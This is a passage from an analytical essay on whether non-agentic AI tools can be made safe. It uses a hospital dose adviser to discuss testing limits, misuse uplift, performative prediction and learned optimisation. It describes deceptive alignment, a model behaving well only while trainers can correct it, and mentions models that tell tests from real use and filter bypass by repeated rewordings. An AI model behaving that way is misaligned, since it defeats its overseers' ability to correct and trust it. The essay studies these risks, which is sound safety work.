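A clean record most often misleads because of *distribution shift*, a systematic difference between the test cases and the cases a system handles in use. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 clean test records belong to patients with kidney failure. For those patients alone, the bound on the error rate is 3 in 100, a hundred times higher than the bound for all 10,000. If the hospital then gives the adviser to its dialysis unit, where every patient has kidney failure, the tests support only the higher bound.

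A hospital can correct for this if it knows which groups matter and tests enough people in each, but combinations of features make that difficult. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient, such as whether they are pregnant or taking a blood thinner, make more than a million possible combinations, so 10,000 records can cover at most 1% of them. The hospital also cannot correct for a drug that came on the market after the test.

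A well-known hospital tool shows how large the gap can be. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company developed it from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues checked it against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre.

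They scored the model by how often it gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Epic had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83, but at Michigan the model scored 0.63. At the alert threshold the hospital used, it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis, or 67%. It also raised alerts for 18% of hospital stays, and about 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis.

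Distribution shift may not explain the whole difference, because the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently from Epic. This hardly matters to a hospital, since either way Epic's test results were a poor guide to how the tool would perform on its wards. A bigger test would not have helped much if the extra records had come from the same three health systems.

Michigan discovered the problem by testing, and hospitals could check every tool on their own recent patients before relying on it, and again each year. This is good advice, but it requires much more testing, because 30,000 cases without an error in Michigan are weaker evidence about how the tool will perform in Texas. Testing also detects a shift only after the new patients have arrived. A bad month before the problem is found might be acceptable for the adviser, but not for a tool whose first serious error could be a catastrophe.

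A model that could tell a test from real use would create a worse version of the same gap. Its test answers would not be representative of its answers on the ward, no matter which hospital's records the testers used.

### Two systems with the same fault

If a hospital can't show that one adviser is reliable enough, it might buy a second from another vendor and send a dose to the clinician only when both agree. Suppose each adviser is dangerously wrong once in 10,000 records. If their errors are independent, and we pessimistically assume that two wrong advisers always agree, a wrong dose gets through once in 100 million records (10,000 × 10,000). The hospital could support this claim by testing each adviser on 30,000 records, instead of the pair on 300 million.

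The calculation depends almost entirely on the advisers' errors being independent. Suppose that one in ten of each adviser's errors is shared, because both misread the same kind of record. Shared errors then occur once in 100,000 cases, and unrelated errors coincide so much less often that they can be ignored. The pair still fails ten times less often than one adviser, but a thousand times more often than the hospital thinks.

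Engineers have long used this method for hardware, where wear in one unit has little to do with wear in another. Programs fail because of design mistakes rather than wear, and different people can make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether this happens.

Knight and Leveson gave students at two American universities the same specification and told them not to discuss it with each other. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to write a program that decided from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Each of the 27 finished programs had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on the same million cases and compared the outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

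The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. But they failed together far more often than they would have by chance, and sometimes eight failed on the same input. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, so separate teams will make mistakes on the same parts.

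Supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Other researchers' experiments confirmed the result, according to Butler and Finelli. In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated it with programs that AI coding agents wrote from the same specification. The agents came from five vendors and produced 69 programs in three programming languages, 21 of which failed the initial test. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) compares the results with the original ones:

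| Who wrote the programs | Cases in a million where two or more should fail, if independent | Cases where two or more did fail |
|---|---|---|
| Students, in Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, in Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, in Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, in Rust | 6 | 424 |

The students' programs failed together about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, and the agents' Pascal and Rust programs about seventy times as often. Shape of Code cautions that every version followed the same specification, which could itself have caused shared mistakes. Even so, the results give a hospital little reason to assume that models from different vendors will make different errors. Those models learned from overlapping text, and the hospital would probably give both advisers the same patient record. If a nurse had entered the patient's weight in pounds instead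 of kilograms, both advisers and the clinician might accept more than twice the correct dose.

The hospital could try to measure how often the advisers fail together, but that would require the lengthy testing that redundancy was meant to avoid. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. Testers who ran them for a century would probably never see a joint failure. They might then assume that the programs fail independently and calculate a joint failure rate hundreds of times lower than the real one. To show that joint failures are rarer than one in ten million hours, they would need 30 million hours of testing, the same as for a single system with that failure rate.

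### What engineers add to testing

People fly in software-controlled aircraft, so engineers must rely on something besides test statistics. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes says they rely on a specification, known operating conditions and a model of how the device works, and that they use tests to try to refute the model.

Pharmacology also has such models. If a drug leaves the body only through the kidneys, a simple equation relates the safe dose to how fast the kidneys work. The equation gives doses even for patients unlike any in the trials, and if it is wrong, a few well-chosen measurements could show that. A trained AI adviser might have learned something equivalent to the equation, or many rough rules that happen to agree with it on the test records. Until researchers can tell which from the adviser's weights, the hospital has only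 the test statistics to go on.

Byrnes thinks engineers will eventually need all of this for AGI, and that nobody is close to providing it. He considers the objection that gradual progress makes it unnecessary, because developers can test each new system in low-stakes conditions, fix what goes wrong and move on to a slightly more capable one. He compares this to worrying that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and so testing one a tenth as powerful, then one twice as powerful as that. The small bombs may all be harmless, but that is weak evidence about the large one if nobody understands what would ignite the atmosphere.

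A commenter replied that Byrnes had judged robust engineering by the wrong standard. The commenter argued that it doesn't have to solve every problem that AI might cause, just as vehicle engineering is useful without solving every problem that cars cause for society. It could achieve very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as making one response from a language model resist certain kinds of attack 99.99% of the time. Byrnes compared this to a car tested only on a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 km/h, which might be 99.99% reliable there and useless at high speed in cold rain. He said that language models are much better at being *reliable*, which means doing a specific thing in a specific situation, than at being *robust* when the situation changes. As evidence, he noted that despite years of trying, nobody had yet made one that users couldn't trick into ignoring its rules.

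Both are right about different systems. Byrnes is thinking of an AI that founds companies and invents new kinds of business, which can't be confined to a fixed set of tasks as a dose adviser can. The hospital can restrict the adviser to adults and forty common drugs, and have ordinary code reject every other request. Pharmacologists can write the specification for that limited range, and 30,000 test cases without an error would support a reliability of 99.99%, or one error in 10,000 cases. Higher reliability would be expensive. Another commenter, who had worked on large cloud-computing systems, said that beyond about 99.9% each further improvement costs far more than the last, partly because engineers have to leave out features and make changes more slowly.

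Limits of this kind also help with the worst errors. One commenter recommended methods that Nancy Leveson, of the 1986 experiment, developed for preventing industrial accidents. Engineers who use them specify the outcomes a system must never produce and the conditions in which those could occur, rather than everything the system should do. For the adviser, a few lines of conventional code could block any dose above a maximum set by pharmacologists, and programmers could check those lines completely. If the maximum were 10 mg, the adviser could still recommend 8 mg to a patient who needs 2 mg, but the code would limit how bad an error could be without anyone having to understand the model.

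Byrnes discusses a similar suggestion for AGI, that developers specify only what it must not do, such as break the law. He replies that a capable system trying to get things done will find loopholes in any list of prohibitions, and that nobody knows how to make it reliably follow the spirit of the list. This objection applies only to a system that looks for loopholes. If the adviser has no goals, it won't look for a way around the maximum dose, so a simple limit is enough. Premise 1 is therefore easier to defend if premise 3 is true.

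Conventional engineering may also be less certain than Byrnes's description suggests. In their 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini complained that there was little hard evidence of how much recommended practices improve reliability. For example, nobody was recording how often properties that engineers had mathematically "proved" about a program later turned out to be false.

### How reliable current AI agents are

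In one of the broadest measurements of AI reliability so far, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. All the models worked as agents, so the results apply only indirectly to tools. One set of 165 tasks, GAIA, required them to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. In the other, τ-bench, they dealt with simulated airline customers and could change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers used only the 26 airline tasks with verified answers.

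The researchers wanted to measure reliability separately from average success. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks has the same average success rate as one that solves every task four times in five, but only the first agent's users can learn which tasks to trust it with. For each task, the researchers calculated a consistency score of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three.

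This was one of twelve metrics. For others, the researchers rephrased each request in five ways, changed the format of the data, and made the programs the agents relied on fail 20% of the time. They also asked the agents to rate their confidence, and used a language model to judge whether the agents had broken rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity.

Over those two years, the models' accuracy improved much faster than their overall reliability, which rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed on some attempts. Most coped well when another program failed or returned data in an unfamiliar format, but many did worse when someone reworded a request. This matters in a hospital, where two doctors will rarely describe a patient in the same words.

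More encouragingly, the agents' stated confidence came to match their success rates more closely, and the most recent models broke rules much less often, though incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation. But on GAIA the agents didn't become noticeably better at identifying which of their answers were wrong, and some of the newest models were worse at it. An adviser could therefore estimate its overall error rate correctly without showing clinicians which doses to double-check.

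Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two sets of tasks and one scaffold for each. Their samples are also far too small to show that serious errors are rare, though they did not set out to show this. By the 3/*n* rule, an agent that handled all 26 airline tasks perfectly could still fail about one time in nine. Running each task five times would not lower that figure much, since repeated runs of one task are not independent cases.

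Some of the agents' difficulties come from the length of their tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, will complete a 50-step task only about 60% of the time. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agents' failures, found that agents competent at separate skills do not reliably succeed at whole tasks, but also found substantial, credible progress on short and narrowly defined tasks. The dose adviser's task is short and narrow, so it should do better than the agents in these studies. However, the reviewed agents also tended to fail when several requirements applied at once, even when they could satisfy each one separately. The adviser faces the same kind of problem when a patient has poor kidneys, a low body weight and a second prescription.

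Rabanser and colleagues argue that the reliability standard should depend on who acts on the output. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person can catch its mistakes, but unacceptable as an autonomous system. They also warn against treating reliability tests as enough to justify deployment, since a consistent and well-calibrated system can still pursue goals its users don't share. A tool without goals can't do that, but it can still cause serious harm while always meeting its specification.

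## How a reliable tool can still cause serious harm

Premise 2 is that a tool does serious harm only through error. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who helped run the 1986 experiment with student programs, disputes a broader version of this premise, the assumption many engineers make that accidents won't happen if nothing fails. She argues that reliability and safety are different properties, and that neither implies the other.

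In engineering, a device *fails* when it does not meet its requirements. A chemical plant that makes its product on schedule while leaking poison into the neighbourhood is therefore reliable but unsafe. The hospital's dose adviser would be unreliable but safe if it returned no answer for one record in twenty and clinicians worked out those doses themselves.

### The Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 during its descent. According to Leveson, the spacecraft's landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded, which was normal and expected. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so their program shut down the descent engines, and the lander crashed.

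The legs and the software had both met their requirements. Leveson calls this a *component interaction accident*, as opposed to one in which a part breaks. The lander's software would have shut down the engines whenever it received those signals, so testers who ran it alone could have sent it the signals a million times and counted every shutdown as a success. To find the problem, they would have had to test the legs and the software together, or notice that the requirements for one didn't account for the other.

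### A dose that follows the specification

The dose adviser can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the liver clears the drug with an enzyme that a common antibiotic blocks, so any dose acts as if it were three times as large. The pharmacologists who listed the forbidden combinations left this pair out. The adviser recommends 3 mg to a patient on the antibiotic, exactly as its specification says, and the patient gets the equivalent of 9 mg. A rule that blocks doses above 10 mg doesn't help, because it checks only the recommended dose of 3 mg.

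If 2% of patients take the antibiotic, a test on 30,000 records includes about 600 of them, and specialists who check against the specification will mark all 600 doses correct. The hospitals can truthfully report that the test found no errors and then overdose 20,000 of the million patients they treat each year.

Making the adviser more reliable could even make it more dangerous. Suppose the specialists whose doses trained it had learned from experience to give these patients 1 mg, and the model learned to recommend that dose. Testers would count those recommendations as errors and report an error rate of 2%. The vendor would then retrain the model to eliminate them, removing the patients' only protection. Leveson describes the same conflict in human operators, who have sometimes prevented accidents by ignoring the prescribed procedure. She writes that the accident at the Three Mile Island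 nuclear plant happened because the operators followed the procedure.

A defender of premise 2 could reply that any harmful dose is an error, whatever the specification says. That makes premise 2 true by definition, but it also makes premise 1 much harder to establish. Testers compare the tool's answers with an answer key, which can't include an interaction that nobody thought of. To discover such an interaction, the hospital would have to give the doses to patients and see what happened, which it can't do overnight with old records.

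Leveson's approach starts from the outcomes a system must never produce, and it could find the interaction before anyone tested any records. One such outcome is too much of the drug building up in a patient. Slow clearance by the liver is an obvious cause, and analysts who asked what slows it would find the antibiotic.

Leveson calls such limits on how a system may do its job *constraints*, and they can conflict. Her example is an automated train door, which must stay shut unless the train has stopped at a platform but must open anywhere in an emergency. The adviser must avoid both overdosing patients and leaving them untreated. Testers can measure both risks, but someone still has to decide how much of one to accept in order to reduce the other.

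### Misuse by capable people

When someone uses a tool to hurt people, the tool's errors protect the victims, so making the tool more reliable makes it more dangerous. The added danger is slight for the dose adviser, since a poisoner could find the same information in a reference book, but it is great for a model with a specialist's knowledge of biology.

The AI company Anthropic addressed this in June 2026, when it released one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has extra safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 lacks some of them and is available only to vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". *Uplift* is the additional ability people get from a model.

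Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain a known kind of weapon that could cause a catastrophe, and deploy it. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judges that it falls short of CB-2, though it says the CB-2 judgement is much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic reached the same conclusions about its successor, Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

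The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from an exercise with a beneficial purpose. Six biologists with PhDs, each working with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Outside graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

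Anthropic infers that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. This may be right, but every team had the model, so the exercise can't show how large the advantage would have been without it. The time saved is also an estimate, and nobody tested the biological designs in a laboratory. In a separate trial, five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic attack, and every plan had critical gaps.

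A laboratory trial the previous summer had less alarming results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The models had no safety classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants attempted hands-on tasks that together model the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

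The trial measured hands-on performance, and random assignment makes the comparison fair. But so few people succeeded that it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with language models also got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

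The two results are compatible because they concern different people, models and outcomes. Hong and colleagues tested whether mid-2025 models could turn novices into competent laboratory workers, and found that they mostly couldn't. They warn against treating this result as an estimate of worst-case risk. Anthropic tested a model a year newer and found that it could help trained scientists a lot with making plans. Its testers also found that the model gave more help to people with more expertise. Anthropic made a similar distinction for Sonnet 5, a less capable model. It considered that model's uplift limited for people who lack the ability to develop such weapons and uncertain for those with expertise. None of this shows how likely anyone is to attempt an attack.

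One response is to write refusals into the specification, so that helping an attacker counts as an error. Fable 5 works roughly this way. When its classifiers detect a request for advanced biology, Anthropic's apps pass it to an older model. Testers can measure how often such a filter works, but a high average success rate is less reassuring when attackers choose the requests. If a filter blocks 99.9% of forbidden requests, someone who tries 1,000 independent wordings has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A determined attacker would learn from each refusal and do better, although a company that closes suspicious accounts can prevent many attempts.

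### Answers that change what they predict

A tool can also cause harm when nobody misuses it and all its predictions come true. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, the economist Oskar Morgenstern had already argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so turn out wrong.

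Let *ŷ* be the published prediction and *y* = *R*(*ŷ*) the outcome after people react to it. The prediction comes true if *ŷ* = *R*(*ŷ*). In the 1950s, Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that at least one such prediction exists if outcomes stay within a fixed range and *R* is continuous, meaning that a small change in the prediction never causes a sudden jump in the outcome.

For example, suppose a navigation service predicts the delay on a bridge, and the more delay it predicts, the more drivers go another way. Let the actual delay in minutes be *y* = 30 − *ŷ*/2, where *ŷ* is the predicted delay. If the service predicts 10 minutes, drivers crowd onto the bridge and wait 25. If it then predicts 25, many stay away and the delay drops to 17.5. If it keeps using the last observed delay as its next prediction, the delay becomes 21.25, then about 19.4, and gradually settles at 20, where the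 prediction matches the actual delay.

If drivers react more strongly, so that *y* = 50 − 1.5*ŷ*, a prediction of 20 is still correct, but the service won't reach it by using each delay as the next prediction. Starting from a prediction of 18, the delays are 23, 15.5 and 26.75 minutes, and the swings keep growing. *Realizing Wardrop Equilbria with Real-Time Traffic Information* (2009) describes a simulation of two routes that produced similar oscillations. Each reported travel time was only as recent as the last car to finish the route, so drivers kept reacting to traffic that had already changed.

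The service can notice the problem with these predictions because they turn out wrong, but a self-fulfilling prediction turns out right. Suppose a hospital gives intensive care only to patients with at least a 30% predicted chance of survival, and that 60% of a group of patients would survive with this care and 10% without it. If a model predicts 60% for this group, the hospital treats them and 60% survive. If a model predicts 10%, the hospital denies them intensive care and 10% survive. Both models' predictions match the outcomes, but the second leads to 50 more deaths per 100 patients.

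The deadly model doesn't need goals, because a model trained on records from years when the hospital turned these patients away would learn the 10% figure. Retraining wouldn't help, because each new year of records would confirm it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such stable points to echo chambers, since people can't learn from the data they collect there that a different model would do better. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however much the predictions influence events, and shows that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

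The hospital could ask for two predictions, one with intensive care and one without. This works well if the records include enough similar patients who received intensive care, but the old policy may have meant that none did. Bengio's Scientist AI is designed to keep a prediction's effects from influencing the prediction, but a hospital could still make an accurate prediction come true by acting on it.

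Route planners are a less deadly example, and Karnofsky chose one, Google Maps, as his model of a tool. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated morning traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome using recommendations from several real services. They varied the share of drivers who followed the recommendations from 0% to 100%. When everyone followed a service, cars used up to 14% fewer of the city's road segments because the routes converged on the same roads.

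The effect on emissions in heavy traffic depended on the city. In Milan, Google Maps and TomTom's services reduced carbon dioxide by 19–22% when everyone used them. In Rome, Bing Maps did best when 20% of drivers followed it, and beyond a certain level of use it raised emissions to 9.1% above the level without any navigation service. A TomTom service designed to save fuel showed much the same pattern as the others, so giving individual drivers greener routes did not necessarily reduce emissions across the city.

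The simulated services relied on typical traffic for the time of day, so they couldn't react to jams that their own advice caused. Real services can, but late information causes other problems. *Informational Braess' Paradox* (2016) shows that giving some drivers more information can, under certain conditions, make even those drivers' journeys longer. Extra congestion isn't a catastrophe, but in these cases it can happen even when no single recommendation is wrong. A tool that advised every bank on when to sell could cause the same problem on a much larger scale.

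### When people stop catching mistakes

A more accurate tool can cause more harm if its users, who are supposed to catch its errors, become less careful. In the earlier estimate, the hospitals' adviser makes 100 dangerous recommendations a year and clinicians catch 90, so ten patients get hurt. Suppose the vendor halves the number of dangerous recommendations to 50, but clinicians now trust the adviser more and catch only 60% of them. Twenty patients then get hurt, twice as many as before.

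Clinicians might relax because they rarely see a mistake. If one dose in 10,000 is dangerously wrong, a clinician who reviews 20 a day will see a dangerous one about once every 500 working days. Halving the error rate would make that once every 1,000 working days, or about every four years. It is hard to stay alert for something that rare, and clinicians who no longer work out doses themselves may also forget how.

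Deadlines can also weaken a human check. Leveson describes the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987. One crew member had the job of closing the doors before departure, and the first officer was meant to stay on deck and confirm they were shut. On the day of the accident, the first officer went back to the wheelhouse early to keep to the schedule, as had become common practice.

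The trial by Hong and colleagues provides some controlled evidence of how people handle unreliable advice. Its participants had four hours of training in using language models, including how to deal with invented answers, and those in the language-model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day. One task was to assemble pieces of DNA, for which the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. The language-model group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet-only group, but its requests were correct about as often. Hong and colleagues point out that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer.

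However, between the second week and the eighth, participants who used the models came to see them as less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. Failed experiments probably taught the users to be more cautious about trusting the models. Clinicians get much weaker feedback, because most patients survive a moderately wrong dose and those who deteriorate were often already ill. The trial also could not show whether using the models erodes skills, because its participants had few to begin with.

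Checking a capable model's answers can be laborious even for experts. The chemists who tested Mythos 5 reported that it presented calculated quantities with equal confidence whether it had found them in a source, estimated them or made them up. The only way to tell was to redo the calculation. If clinicians had to do that for every dose, the adviser would save them little time. Explanations might make checking easier, but *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns that they can also increase misplaced trust if they don't reflect how the system reached its answer.

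An accurate summary can also omit an important drawback. Stuart Armstrong made this point about very capable tools in *Tools versus agents*. If developers define a good summary by a list of things it must cover, and the list leaves out something people value, such as their autonomy, the tool won't account for it when ranking plans. Suppose the adviser recommends a sedative and correctly reports the expected recovery time, cost and risk of infection, but doesn't mention that the drug makes elderly patients unsteady, because nobody put falls on the list. If heavier sedation shortens recovery, the top-ranked plans will be the ones that cause the most falls, and a clinician who checks every number in the summary will still approve them.

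Armstrong doubted that people could solve this by comparing summaries and picking the best ones, because they wouldn't know what had been left out. Developers could practise on simple problems where people know the whole plan, but he saw no guarantee that the results would carry over to plans that affect the future of humanity. One commenter objected that he was assuming an opaque system, when people could follow the reasoning of many AI systems of the time. Another replied that most methods then in use were hard to read, and large language models have since strengthened that point. Omissions are a much smaller problem for a hospital, where a pharmacist can look up a sedative's side effects.

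### What wider testing can catch

Testers could find many of these harms by testing the hospital and the adviser together, instead of checking the adviser's answers against an answer key. The hospital could use the adviser in some randomly chosen wards and compare how patients fared there and in the other wards. An interaction that affects 2% of patients and injures one in ten of those would cause about 20 extra injuries among 10,000 patients. The hospital could notice that increase if such injuries are otherwise rare, but a trial of that size would probably miss an interaction that injures one patient in 100,000.

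The hospital could also test its clinicians by secretly inserting 200 dangerous recommendations into their work, with a second check to stop any from reaching a patient. If the clinicians caught 180, the catch rate would be 90%, give or take about four percentage points. Repeating the test every year would show whether their attention was slipping, and having them set some doses without the adviser would show whether they were losing that skill. These tests would not reveal a drawback that nobody involved knew to look for.

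Self-fulfilling predictions are harder to test for, because someone has to stop the prediction from determining the treatment. The hospital would have to give intensive care to some patients who the model predicts will die, and see how many survive. This is ethically easier when doctors doubt whether the care helps. For route planners, randomly assigning individual drivers isn't enough. Cornacchia and colleagues note that drivers who follow the recommendations share the roads with those who don't, so the two groups affect each other. Researchers could instead simulate the whole city, as in that study, or have a service change its recommendations for everyone on randomly chosen days.

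Misuse is the hardest of these harms to test for, because real attackers don't take part in the testing. Testers who play attackers can show that an attack is possible, but if they fail, someone with more time or skill might still succeed. Companies therefore need to limit who can use the most dangerous capabilities, as Anthropic does by vetting users. Even so, Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state determined to get at Mythos 5's unprotected biological capabilities could have a significant chance of succeeding, for instance by stealing the model's weights.

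Some defences have to work even when an attacker has the model. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends putting much of the effort into these. For example, companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' orders. Such defences also need testing against capable models. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to design DNA that would get past this kind of screening, it produced workable designs that evaded at least one screening method for two of ten pathogens.

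## Whether a system trained only to answer can acquire goals

Premise 3 requires a tool to have no goals about what happens after it answers. Bengio and colleagues use the term *implicit agency* for goal-directed behaviour that a system's designers never specified, and they suspect that most worries about misaligned AI stem from it. If a hospital's dose adviser had such a goal, the hospital might never notice, because the adviser would still take in records and return doses.

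There are several accounts of how a system trained only to answer could acquire goals. A planner might act like an agent just by being very good at planning. Training might happen to produce a model that pursues its own objective, or a model that learns to predict human writing might also pick up human drives.

### Harmful plans with high scores

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, answered Karnofsky's May 2012 critique a month later. According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, he listed several ways in which a tool is about as hard to specify and make safe as an agent. "Show people plans instead of acting on them" is a simple instruction in English, but a program that followed it would have to work out what the user wants, predict what each plan would lead to, find good plans among a vast number, and explain them. An agent needs most of the same abilities, and Yudkowsky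 thought they would be about as hard to get right in a tool.

When a score leaves out something that matters, as in the sedative example, a more capable planner is more dangerous. Suppose a hospital asks a planning program how to shorten patients' stays, and the program scores each plan by cost and days in hospital, ignoring what happens after people go home. Suppose also that one in a million possible plans does serious harm but outscores every acceptable plan, for instance by discharging frail patients who then die at home. A weak program that examines 1,000 plans has a 0.1% chance of finding such a plan. A program that examines ten million will find about ten and rank them at the top of its list, which is not an error because they do have the best scores.

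*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* explains this pattern with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. In its apocryphal example, a factory with a quota for the number of nails makes huge quantities of tiny, useless ones, and when the quota changes to weight, it makes enormous ones that are just as useless.

Bostrom raised the same problem in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, with an example from electronics. Researchers used an automatic search to design a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal without using a component that engineers consider essential. The search succeeded by turning the circuit board into a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers.

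Bostrom worried about programs capable enough to plan their own searches. The plan most likely to find an answer might begin with acquiring more computers and stopping people from interrupting the search. He concluded that it may be better to build an agent on purpose than to let one emerge by accident from a powerful search. He was more hopeful about oracles, partly because people could put the same question to several and compare the answers, but he warned that an oracle would give great power to whoever controlled it.

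The usual reply is that a system can search for a plan without wanting anyone to carry it out. The hospital's planner ranks its plans in the same order whether or not anyone will follow them, so it has no reason to hide the deaths. An administrator who asks what the top plan does to frail patients can get a true answer and then add deaths at home to the score. Bostrom's worry also depends on what the program can include in its plans. A route planner chooses only among roads, so its plans cannot include buying a computer. A program that can write and run code while it works is much closer to the case he had in mind.

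This reply seems right, and it makes powerful planners mainly a problem for premise 2, because they can do harm without making an error or having a goal. They become a problem for premise 3 if the score depends on how people react, as in Armstrong's objection to Karnofsky. Yudkowsky expected developers to gradually adopt such scores, because people often can't check a good planner's reasons. For example, a chess program's full reason for a move is a tree of billions of continuations. Users would ask for plans they can understand, and developers would make understandability part of the score.

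### Models that learn to search

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky mostly discussed programs in which people had written the search procedure. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked when training might produce a search that nobody intended. They call a system an *optimiser* if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching. Many trained models may not be optimisers either, because training did the searching and the finished model only applies the weights it found. If the finished model runs a search itself, Hubinger and colleagues call it a *mesa-optimiser*.

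They use a simple formula to show when training would favour such a model. Let *N* be the number of different kinds of case and *P* the total effort that training can spend. Let *x* be the amount of searching the model does on each case in use, and *f*(*x*) the effort needed to train a model that can search that much. Training divides its remaining effort among all the kinds of case, but the model can devote its whole search to the case in front of it. Each case therefore benefits from

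(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

Suppose *P* is 1,000 and *f*(*x*) is *x*/10. With 5 kinds of case, a model that uses only ready-made rules gets 200 on each, while a model that puts everything into search gets 100. With 100 kinds, the rules give only 10 on each, while search still gives 100.

Hubinger and colleagues say their formula makes many questionable simplifications. Still, it gives some reason to expect that a dose adviser that handles only adults and forty common drugs would learn rules, while a chatbot that people ask about everything would learn to search. They also expect search to be more likely in models that can store intermediate results, which current models do when they write out their reasoning before answering. Learning to predict people may also make search more likely, since people plan, and a model might reuse whatever it needs to predict their plans.

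A model that searches may search for the wrong thing. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a program trained to reach the door in mazes where every door happens to be red. Training can't separate a program that looks for doors from one that looks for red things, because both score perfectly. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the program that looks for red things will navigate competently to those objects instead of the door. Testers could discover this by varying the mazes.

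Varied tests wouldn't help if a model behaved well only while people could still change it. Hubinger and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment*. They imagine a program whose objective is to reach corner B of a grid as often as possible, while its trainers want it to reach corner A. It will run five times, and the trainers can adjust it only after the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, training changes its objective, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs and to B on the rest, it reaches B three times.

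A real model would behave this way only if its objective extended beyond the current run, it knew what training selects for, and it expected that selection to end. The usual reply is that the dose adviser's training doesn't reward an objective that extends beyond the run. Each record is scored separately, so a model that gave a worse dose now in order to have more influence later would get a worse score. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say it isn't clear when training would reward lasting objectives, and think the most plausible case is a task that needs them, such as one that requires planning between runs. An agent that manages a ward for months might have such a task, but an adviser with no memory does not.

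Training that doesn't reward a lasting objective won't necessarily remove one. A model that gives correct doses so that the hospital will keep using it scores as well as a model that just gives correct doses. Which one training produces depends on which weights the search reaches first, and nobody can predict this well. Hubinger and colleagues did not think any machine-learning system of 2019 was a dangerous mesa-optimiser. Their argument shows that a model can have a hidden objective and still get excellent training results, but it gives little evidence of how likely this is.

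### Human drives in a model of human text

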